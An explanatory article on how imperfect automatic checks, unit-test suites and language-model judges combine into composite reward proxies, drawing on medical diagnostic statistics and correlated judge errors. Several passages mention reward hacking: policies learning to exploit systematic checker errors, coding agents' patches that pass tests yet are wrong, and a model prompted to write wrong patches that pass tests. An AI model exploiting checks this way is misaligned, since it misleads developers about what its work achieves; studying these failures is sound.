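# Optimizing against proxies built from imperfect components with known error rates

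## Composite proxies and the error rates of their parts

Developers train AI models, and choose among their outputs, using scores that a computer can assign thousands of times. The outcome they want, such as a correct proof or a program that does what its user asked, is usually too slow or too expensive to check by hand each time, so they optimize a measurable substitute, called a *proxy*. Many proxies combine several smaller checks according to a rule, and each check is sometimes wrong. Whether a higher score still means a better outcome depends on how these errors combine and how strongly the optimization selects for them.

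Suppose three automatic checks grade a model's answer to a mathematics problem, and the answer passes if at least two accept it. The first compares the answer's text with the key, the second compares their numerical values, and the third is another language model acting as a judge. If the key is 1/3 and the model answers 12/36, which is correct, the text comparison rejects the answer but the other two checks accept it, so it passes. If the key is 10,000 and the model answers 10,001, the text comparison correctly rejects the answer, but a numerical check with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand accepts it, so the judge's decision determines whether the wrong answer passes.

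A *component* of the proxy can be a check that returns pass or fail, a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with an expected value), or a single criterion in a grading rubric. A *composite* is a score or verdict that a fixed rule forms from several components. The rule might require all of them to pass, require a majority to pass, or add up weighted points.

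### Error rates of a single check

Two rates describe how a component errs. The *true positive rate* (TPR, also called sensitivity or recall) is the share of truly good outputs that it passes. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of truly bad outputs that it passes. The running example from here on is a proxy with three checks, each with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, grading outputs of which 20% are truly good. For one of these checks and 1,000 outputs, the counts are:

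| | Truly good | Truly bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Check fails | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Youden's J* is the TPR minus the FPR, here 0.7. If a pass earns one point and a fail earns none, J is also the gap in average score between good outputs (0.9 points) and bad ones (0.2). A J of 1 means the check is perfect, 0 means it is no better than chance, and a negative J means it passes bad outputs more often than good ones (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026, *Rate or Fate?*).

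The *positive predictive value* (PPV), which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of passed outputs that are truly good. Here it is 180 out of 340, or 0.53. So a check with a respectable J of 0.7 still leaves a pile of accepted outputs that is barely more than half good. Bad outputs outnumber good ones four to one, and a fifth of them is nearly as many as nine tenths of the good ones. Writing π for the share of good outputs among the candidates,

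PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

With the same two rates, the PPV rises to 0.82 when half the candidates are good and drops to 0.19 when only one in twenty is.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor guide. The example check is right 82% of the time, but a check that failed every answer would be right 80% of the time despite having a J of zero. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, collected 413,562 verdicts from language models judging each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time. But GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right almost as often.

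Both rates are averages, so they don't show which outputs the check gets wrong. An error is *random* if its chance depends only on whether the output is good or bad. For example, with an FPR of 0.2, every bad output has the same one-in-five chance of passing. An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the output or the question, so that it recurs. The tolerance check above is a real example of systematic error. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave off-by-one answers to four configurations of mathematics checkers, and one configuration accepted 16.0% of them. It accepted all of those where the correct answer was 10,000 or more and none of the rest.

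A random error of 16% would have the same FPR but very different consequences, because a *policy* (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs) cannot learn to trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, stresses that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error.

### Redundant checks and distinct checks

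The three graders of the answer 12/36 are *redundant*, meaning that they all judge the same fact, whether the answer is right. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, built a small redundant composite. A rule-based program checks each answer first, and a language model checks only the answers the program rejects, so an answer passes if either accepts it. This recovered correct answers in unusual formats, raising the TPR by about three points while the PPV stayed above 98%. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) uses another redundant set, in which four rule-based configurations, from exact text match to one that treats percentages and decimals as equal, score every answer against the same key.

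*Distinct* checks each test a different requirement. In SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair bugs in open-source Python projects, some tests confirm that the bug is gone, others confirm that nothing else broke, and a repair counts only if all of them pass (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Rubrics also combine distinct checks, usually by assigning points to each. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and a response earns their points by avoiding those faults. A response that meets a 5-point criterion, misses a 3-point one and avoids a fault weighted −2 scores 7 out of 10.

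Errors combine differently in the two cases because redundant checks all test the same thing, while distinct checks test different requirements. When redundant checks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so each extra check is evidence about the others (how much evidence depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes). Distinct checks can disagree without any of them being wrong, since the output may meet one requirement and miss another. If an output must pass every check, a wrong answer gets past three redundant checks only if all three err. A program that breaks one of three requirements gets through if the one check on that requirement errs and the other two work properly. A set of distinct checks may also leave a requirement uncovered, which making the existing checks more accurate would not fix.

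### Two ways of optimizing a proxy

In *best-of-n*, the developer draws n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more *selection pressure*, which is how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring outputs. Rejection sampling, a related method, draws outputs until the check accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, point out that with unlimited draws the expected correctness of the accepted output approaches the check's PPV. They measure the benefit as the PPV minus the share of good outputs before selection. For a single check in the running example, the gain is 0.53 − 0.20 = 0.33.

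*Group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO) changes the model itself. It is a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check supplies the reward. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of outputs and scores them. An output's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm then updates the model to make outputs with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely.

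If three of eight outputs pass, the mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each passing output has an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one has −0.77. A bad output that passes gets the same +1.29 as a good one. At the start of training, nearly half of the outputs that pass the example check are bad. Gupta and Joshi interpret the algorithm as amplifying whatever the check accepts, including false positives. If all eight outputs score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

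### Audited error rates

Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three popular ones on the outputs of a strong open-weight reasoning model. The PPV was above 99%, but the average TPR was only 86%. The average fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of mathematics problems, and one of the programs had a TPR of 47% on general science questions. Much of the loss comes from trivial differences in how answers are written. Xin generated mathematically identical rewrites of correct answers, and the four configurations tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of one configuration's failures. These percentages can't be used as TPRs for a training run, because real models don't add stray full stops at the rate Xin did.

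Unit tests mostly err the other way, by passing bad code, because a test suite covers only the behaviour its writers thought of. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 attempts by coding agents that had passed every official test on five benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI auditor wrote new tests based on the requirements in the task description, kept only those that the reference solution passed, and ran them on the agent's code. The audit refuted 1,545 attempts, or 34.4%, which puts the PPV of the official suites at about 0.66. Estimating the FPR requires assuming that every attempt that failed the official tests was truly bad. On that assumption, 5,920 of the agents' 8,862 total attempts were bad, and the suites passed 26% of those.

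Other audits give lower figures. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 873 rewarded attempts from the training data of an open coding agent, ran each alongside the reference fix, and had a language model review the differences. The model classified 6.9% as wrong fixes. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks in the *TestJack* audit, model review flagged 12 of 1,344 passing patches. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a wrong fix. Yao and colleagues count violations of implied requirements, while Rajan's 6.9% covers only differences on cases the task describes, and the reviewing model may classify those as harmless.

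The reference used to measure a proxy's errors can also be wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests per task, and compared the test results with those from an extended suite of about 105 tests per task. The extended suite rejected 2,821 of the rewarded programs, but an audit confirmed only about 48% of these as wrong.

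Many tests also reject good work. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model could not reliably solve, and they found material flaws in 59.4%. The most common flaw was a test that requires a specific implementation detail, for example by importing a function under a name that the task never mentions. The 59.4% figure does not extend to the benchmark's other 362 tasks, because the 138 reviewed were the most likely to have this flaw. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests accept incomplete fixes.

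A checker's error rates also depend on who writes it. When 19 language models wrote executable checkers for *VerifierBench* (2026), every model's checkers leaned towards rejection, with TPRs between 21% and 70% and FPRs between 4% and 21%. But model-written checkers can be accurate. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checker for each theorem, and one of the paper's authors confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections by hand.

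Language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting. The figures that Gupta and Joshi collect allow a rough comparison with the running example:

| Check | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge on MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
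| One check of the running example | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The reward model in the third row is an exception because it rejects far too much. Judges' false positives are often systematic. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to pass a wrong answer when it came from themselves or a model of the same family. In one of the surveyed studies, Llama-3-70B passed single symbols and stock opening phrases, with no solution behind them, 80.6% of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 passed them only 6.0% of the time.

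Published "false positive" percentages need checking before they are used in a formula, because they may be shares of all verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues report 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for GPT-4o-mini as a judge of medical rubrics. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. If half the criteria were truly unmet, the FPR in the sense used here would be about 21%.

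### What a "known" error rate is

Almost every rate above is "known" only in the sense that someone collected one fixed set of outputs, obtained a trusted label for each, and counted. Such a rate depends on both the check and the set. In Xin's off-by-one trial, the rate was 16.0% because 206 of the 1,287 correct answers were 10,000 or larger. The same program would have given 0% on a set with only smaller answers and 100% on a set with only answers that large.

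Error rates depend as much on the model that produced the outputs as on the questions. Huang and colleagues measured lower TPRs on outputs from strong reasoning models than on outputs from weaker ones. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it succeeded on 22.4% of them (Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5%, from an earlier version of the audit). Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% with the same prompt and tests.

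Gupta and Joshi found hardly any error rates measured during training, when the outputs change from one update to the next. The 0.9 and 0.2 in the running example are likewise known to hold only for outputs the model produced before it was optimized against the checks.

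## How independent component errors combine

The simplest assumption about a set of checks is *conditional independence*. Among good outputs, and separately among bad ones, an error by one check makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. Probabilities then multiply. In the running example a good output passes all three checks with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and a bad one does so with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If the checks are redundant, so that all three judge the same fact, they sort 1,000 outputs like this:

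| Checks passed | Truly good | Truly bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145.8 | 6.4 | 96% |
| 2 | 48.6 | 76.8 | 39% |
| 1 | 5.4 | 307.2 | 2% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 409.6 | 0.05% |

A composite rule decides how many rows of this table to accept. The general formulas, which Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive for medical tests, also cover checks of unequal quality. With true positive rates t₁, t₂ and t₃, the composite's TPR is

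- all must pass: t₁t₂t₃
- majority: t₁t₂ + t₁t₃ + t₂t₃ − 2t₁t₂t₃
- any may pass: 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)(1 − t₃)

In the majority formula, each product of two rates includes the case where all three checks pass, so the sum counts that case three times and the last term takes two of them away. Putting the false positive rates into the same formulas gives the composite's FPR. For the running example:

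| Rule | TPR | FPR | J | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| All must pass | 0.729 | 0.008 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Majority | 0.972 | 0.104 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Any may pass | 0.999 | 0.488 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The majority rule has the best J, but all-must-pass has the best PPV. The difference comes from outputs that pass exactly two checks, which make up 24% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. Accepting them raises J, the gap between the pass rates of good and bad outputs. But bad outputs are four times as common overall, so only 39% of this group is good, and accepting it lowers the PPV from 0.96 to 0.70.

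For rejection sampling, the metric that matters is PPV, so all-must-pass is the better rule, although it requires about 6.6 draws per accepted output instead of 3.6 with a single check. For training, the metric that matters is J, which is the average difference in reward between good and bad outputs. Under all-must-pass, 27% of good outputs receive no reward.

Which rule makes the fewest wrong verdicts depends on how common good outputs are. With these error rates, all-must-pass is the best of the three rules when fewer than 28% of outputs are good, majority is best between 28% and 93%, and any-may-pass is best above 93%. Böttcher and colleagues find the same pattern for two medical tests, where requiring both to be positive works better for rare diseases and requiring only one works better for common ones. The share of good outputs changes as a policy trains, so a rule that suited its first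 outputs may not suit its later ones.

The order of the checks affects the resources they use but not the error rates. Under all-must-pass, checking can stop as soon as an output fails. In the example, this reduces the average from 3 checks per output to about 1.5. A developer can also run the least resource-intensive check first.

### When another check helps

An extra check under all-must-pass acts only on outputs that have passed the earlier checks. Suppose the first check passes 180 good outputs and 160 bad ones. A second removes 18 of the good and 128 of the bad, or 9% of all good outputs and 16% of all bad ones, so J rises from 0.70 to 0.77. A third removes another 8% of all good outputs but only 3% of all bad ones, because few bad outputs are left, and J falls to 0.72. If the existing composite passes good outputs at rate T and bad ones at rate F, and the new check has corresponding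 rates t and f, adding the check raises J only when F(1 − f) is larger than T(1 − t). The PPV, however, rises with every independent check whose J is positive.

Under any-may-pass, an extra check affects only the outputs that have failed every earlier check, and most of those are bad. The second check passes 18 more good outputs and 128 more bad ones. J falls to 0.63 and the PPV to 0.41, and the third check lowers both again. Adding two checks, each as good as the first, therefore makes the composite worse than one check alone.

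With ten checks, both extreme rules work poorly. Requiring every check to pass keeps only 35% of good outputs (0.9 to the tenth power), though it accepts only about one bad output in ten million. Requiring just one pass accepts 89% of bad outputs. In theory, requiring at least six passes would do far better, keeping 99.8% of good outputs and accepting 0.6% of bad ones.

Voting of this kind works only if the threshold lies between the two error rates. A simple majority of three checks that each pass 70% of bad outputs passes 78% of them, because most of the votes are wrong. Language-model judges can be that lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a majority vote of 14 models caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. Changing only the threshold, to a "minority veto" that rejects an output once a few judges object (four gave the best results), raised this to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of the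 valid outputs.

### Composite reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers met this problem decades before anyone trained a language model. To measure the accuracy of a new test they need to know who really has the disease, and for many diseases no perfect test exists. A common remedy is a *composite reference standard*, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule and treats the result as the truth. In one South African study, for example, a child counted as having tuberculosis if any one of four examinations was positive: a bacterial culture, a smear under the microscope, a chest X-ray or a skin test. (A positive result corresponds to a pass here, and a patient with the disease to a good output.)

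Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, worked out the algebra for this any-positive rule. Each added test raises the TPR, and also the FPR unless every test has an FPR of zero. They conclude that the composite is sure to improve on a single imperfect test only if every component has an FPR of zero and the composite's errors are independent of those of the new test under study. If the new test tends to make the same mistakes as the composite, it will look more accurate than it is. Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, show that adding tests can make a composite less accurate, and that the resulting estimates vary with the disease's prevalence, so two studies using the same composite may not be comparable.

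The condition on the FPR helps explain why the any-may-pass checker of Huang and colleagues worked well. Its first part, a rule-based program, almost never accepts a wrong answer, so it adds hardly any false positives to those of the second part, a language model. Combining two lenient judges under the same rule would work much worse.

A stricter rule isn't a safe default either. *Combination of Individual Tests to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Chlamydia trachomatis Detection* reports that requiring two or more positive results preserved a low FPR but lost so many true cases that the extra tests added only cost. MacLean, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, compared several rules on patients in New Delhi with suspected tuberculosis outside the lungs. Each patient had four tests. The table gives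 the TPR and FPR in percent for three forms of the disease:

| Rule | Lymph nodes | Meninges | Pleura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 90.1 / 0.7 | 60.5 / 0.8 | 75.4 / 0.6 |
| Any of the four | 99.8 / 16.1 | 95.0 / 11.7 | 98.9 / 26.3 |
| At least two | 97.1 / 0.4 | 64.4 / 1.2 | 75.5 / 0.7 |
| All four | 26.4 / 0.0 | 17.8 / 0.0 | 9.0 / 0.0 |

For the lymph nodes, requiring two positive tests beats culture alone on both rates. For the pleura, the same rule is no more accurate than culture alone, despite three further tests per patient. The all-four rule has a low TPR at every site because smear microscopy detects only 15% to 28% of cases, and a composite that requires every test to be positive can't have a higher TPR than its least sensitive test. The samples were small and some of the estimates are imprecise, such as the 64.4% for the meninges, which has an interval from 46% to 87%.

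These figures come from a *latent class model*, which uses the pattern of agreement among the tests to estimate each test's error rates and each patient's probability of disease, without a perfect reference. Dendukuri and colleagues recommend such models because a composite classifies each case as yes or no and discards the uncertainty. The model estimated a 0.54 probability of pleural tuberculosis for one group of MacLean and colleagues' patients, who had two positive tests and two negative ones. The any-positive and at-least-two rules classified all of these patients as ill, while the stricter rules classified them all as healthy. The majority rule in the running example loses information in the same way, because it gives the same verdict to outputs that are 96% likely to be good and outputs that are 39% likely to be good. A weighted sum of the components' verdicts could distinguish them.

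Giving every check an equal vote also underuses a check that is better than the others. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 possible rules for combining three COVID-19 antigen tests, assuming independence. The tests had TPRs of 74.8%, 68.1% and 68.7%, and the third had no recorded false positives. One of the best rules counts a sample as positive if the third test is positive or both of the others are. It has a TPR of 84.6% and an FPR of 0.003%. A majority vote would have the same FPR but a TPR of only 79%, because it lets two negative results overrule a positive from the third test.

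### Distinct requirements and near misses

When each check tests a different requirement and a good output must meet them all, the natural rule is to require every check to pass. The TPR is then the same product as before, 0.729 for three checks. Majority voting makes no sense here, since a program that breaks one of three requirements would pass 85% of the time, mostly because the checks for the other two correctly pass it. But under the all-must-pass rule, the share of good outputs rejected grows quickly with the number of requirements. If each of 100 unit tests wrongly rejected just 1% of correct programs, independently of the others, the suite would reject 63% of correct programs.

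The FPR no longer has a single value. Suppose each check passes an output that meets its requirement with probability 0.9 and one that breaks it with probability 0.2. Then the chance that a bad output passes all three checks depends on how bad it is:

- one requirement broken: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162
- two broken: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036
- all three broken: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

An output that fails exactly one requirement, a *near miss*, is about twenty times as likely to pass all three checks as one that fails all three requirements. Three checks separate near misses from good outputs no better than one check does. Good outputs pass all three 4.5 times as often as near misses (0.729 against 0.162), the same ratio as for a single check (0.9 against 0.2), because near misses pass the checks on the two requirements they meet as often as good outputs do. If 20% of outputs are good and the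 rest are near misses, the PPV is 0.53, the same as with one check.

The composite's FPR is the average of these three probabilities, weighted by how often each kind of bad output occurs. It therefore changes when the policy changes, even if every component's error rates stay exactly the same. Suppose a policy meets each requirement with probability p, independently of the other two, and training raises p:

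| p | Good outputs | Near misses among bad outputs | Composite FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 19% | 0.051 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 55% | 0.103 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 90% | 0.149 | 0.93 |

The FPR nearly triples because more of the remaining failures are near misses. The PPV still rises, since good outputs become more common faster than bad ones become harder to catch. But a developer who measured an FPR of 0.051 at the start and kept using it would expect about 2.5% of accepted outputs at p = 0.9 to be bad, when the true share is 7%.

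A similar shift occurs in single checks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as judges of answers written by 15 models. The judges accepted correct answers at a high rate whoever wrote them, but they rejected a far smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. Weaker models made surface errors, such as self-contradictions, that were easy to catch, and these became rarer as the writers improved. So a composite of real judges may face near misses in place of obvious failures while each component's own FPR also rises.

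Redundancy can reduce the errors of a set of checks that each cover a different requirement. If three independent checks covered each of the three requirements and voted by majority, and an output had to win all three votes, a good output would pass with probability 0.972³ = 0.918, up from 0.729 with one check per requirement. A near miss would pass with probability 0.972² × 0.104 = 0.098, down from 0.162. The scheme needs nine checks instead of three. Böttcher and colleagues note the similarity to work by John von Neumann, Edward Moore and Claude Shannon on building reliable computers from unreliable parts.

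### Bounds that need no independence

Some guarantees hold whether or not the errors are independent. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) study models that train on answers assembled from their own solutions to smaller problems. If the method of assembly is sound, a wrong answer must contain at least one wrong part, so the probability that the answer is wrong is at most the sum of the parts' error probabilities. The same bound applies to a verdict that combines several checks, provided that the combined verdict is right whenever every check is right.

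The bound is useful when errors are rare. Ten checks that are each wrong 1% of the time give a composite that is wrong at most 10% of the time, or 9.6% if the errors are independent. At higher error rates, the bound guarantees little. Shin and colleagues consider ten components that are each right 90% of the time. The assembled answer is right 90% of the time if all ten fail on the same problems, 35% if they fail independently, as computed earlier, and never if each fails on a different tenth of the problems.

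The way the components are combined can also be unsound, in which case the bound has a second term for the errors that remain when every component is correct. In a test suite, that term corresponds to programs that break a requirement no test covers.

For redundant checks, Böttcher and colleagues give the corresponding limits on the TPR and FPR separately. Under the all-must-pass rule, the three checks of the running example could have a composite TPR anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 and an FPR from 0 to 0.2. In the worst case the PPV is 0.47, which is lower than for one check alone and well below the 0.96 expected if the checks were independent. A majority vote could have an FPR as high as 0.3, if every bad output that passes one check also passes exactly one other.

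Real checks are not always independent. In data on nine COVID-19 antibody tests, Böttcher and colleagues found that two tests both detected an infection about 40% more often, on average, than they would if they were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that in juries of language models, the number of judges matters less than how strongly their errors depend on one another.

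## When components make the same mistakes

Checks that grade the same output often share parts. If the expected values in a test suite come from a reference solution with a bug, every test that triggers the bug rejects correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, are wrong. Language-model judges share training data and methods, so they may all accept the same plausible but wrong argument.

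### Covariance between two checks

The formulas for independent checks need one extra term. The *covariance* of two checks among bad outputs is the share of bad outputs that both pass, minus the share that both would pass if their errors were independent. The definition is the same among good outputs, though the value can differ. With TPRs t₁ and t₂, FPRs f₁ and f₂, and covariances c₊ among good outputs and c₋ among bad ones, the composite's rates are

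- all must pass: TPR = t₁t₂ + c₊ and FPR = f₁f₂ + c₋
- any may pass: TPR = t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂ − c₊ and FPR = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − c₋

*Correlation*, written r, puts covariance on a standard scale. For two checks with the same FPR f, r is c₋ / (f(1 − f)), so 0 means no association and 1 means the checks always agree. If two checks from the running example each have an FPR of 0.2 and r = 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and requiring both to pass gives an FPR of 0.12 instead of 0.04. The TPR also rises, from 0.81 to 0.855, because the checks tend to reject the same good outputs. Under any-may-pass, positive covariance lowers both rates.

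Running the same test twice is an obvious way to get correlated errors. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, analyse data from patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the errors were independent, counting a patient as positive if either test was positive should have found 99% of cancers, but the second test missed the same patient as the first, so the TPR stayed at 90%. Ten cases are very few, but among the 1,299 patients without cancer, the correlation between the two tests' errors was 0.48, and the combined FPR was 13.6% instead of the 18.9% expected with independent errors.

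Tests that work in different ways share fewer errors. In *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017) tested 1,197 sheep for a bacterial gut infection, using two brands of antibody test and one test for the bacterium's DNA. Each antibody test detected only about 18% of infected sheep. If their errors were independent, both would be positive in 3% of infected sheep, but the estimated covariance of 0.108 raises that to about 14%. Both gave a false positive on the same animal in about 3% of healthy sheep, ten times the rate expected from independent errors. The DNA test's errors were nearly independent of the antibody tests' errors.

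Ignoring the covariance distorted the estimates of each test's accuracy. Mathevon and colleagues fitted a latent class model to the three tests' results. When they assumed that all errors were independent, the estimated TPRs of the antibody tests rose from about 18% to 70% and 80%, while that of the DNA test fell from 47.5% to 31.3%. Under that assumption, only infection can explain why two tests agree so often, so the model treated the antibody tests' shared results as correct and lowered its estimate for the DNA test, which disagreed with them. A developer who estimates judges' error rates from how often they agree runs the same risk if two of the judges are nearly identical.

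### Three checks that sometimes share a verdict

A simple model extends the running example to three correlated checks. With probability 0.5, the three checks share a single verdict, which is as accurate as one check's. Otherwise they err independently. Each check still has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and the correlation between any two is 0.5. The composite's FPR under all-must-pass is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, thirteen times the 0.008 it would be if the checks always erred independently.

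| Rule | TPR | FPR | J | PPV | PPV if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All must pass | 0.815 | 0.104 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Majority | 0.936 | 0.152 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Any may pass | 0.950 | 0.344 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The PPV of all-must-pass falls from 0.96 to 0.66, so a third of the accepted outputs are bad, up from 4%. Auditing each check separately would not reveal this, because no component's error rate has changed. False positives from different checks add up under any-may-pass, so it improves now that many of them fall on the same outputs.

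Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Under all-must-pass, the PPV rose with every check when errors were independent, but now it peaks at three checks and falls to 0.61 with ten. The extra checks keep rejecting good outputs, but the FPR can't drop below 0.1 because half the time all the checks repeat one verdict. With unlimited checks, the PPV would fall back to 0.53, its value for one check. Selecting high-scoring outputs also favours those that exploit a shared error.

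Shared errors weaken redundant checks more than distinct ones. A near miss passes three distinct checks with probability 0.162 if their errors are independent, and correlation can raise that to at most 0.2, the FPR of the check on the broken requirement. For an output that breaks all three requirements, correlation can raise the probability from 0.008 to 0.2.

### The effective number of votes

Many proxies average their components' verdicts, and correlation limits how much noise averaging can remove. Suppose m checks have errors with the same variance v, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

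(mv + m(m − 1)rv) / m² = v(1 + (m − 1)r) / m.

For independent checks, the variance of the average would be v divided by the number of checks. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent checks that would leave the same amount of noise, called the *effective number of votes*:

m / (1 + (m − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for people interviewed in clusters. As m grows, the variance of the average approaches rv and the effective number approaches 1/r. With r = 0.5, three checks are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more checks never raises the effective number above two.

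### Nine judges and about two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for a panel of nine language models from seven developers. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as the truth. Each judge was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs.

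The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five provided 1.96, and adding any number of similar judges would not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time.

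The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error rates but voted independently, accounting for some pairs being harder than others. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, the panel had 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes and did worse than its best member.

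Some of what counts as shared error may be disagreement with the human labels. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data on which people disagreed most. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and only 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456.

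Asking one judge repeatedly is worse still, because repetition averages out the randomness in its answers but not its systematic errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Using five votes from the smallest model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

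More accurate judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three-judge panel consisted of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the six-judge panel added three Gemini models.

| Panel | Mean accuracy of a judge | Mean r | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
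|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on about 4.9% of them, instead of 0.6%. Adding the five weaker models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes and slightly raised the majority's accuracy, because the errors of frontier and open-weight judges were only weakly correlated (0.07).

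The most accurate panel in the table has the fewest effective votes. The effective vote count describes how much noise averaging removes, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, used 21 judge configurations equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes, and that panel still outperformed each of its members. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes a related objection, that an average over all items can miss a judge whose value comes from a few close votes.

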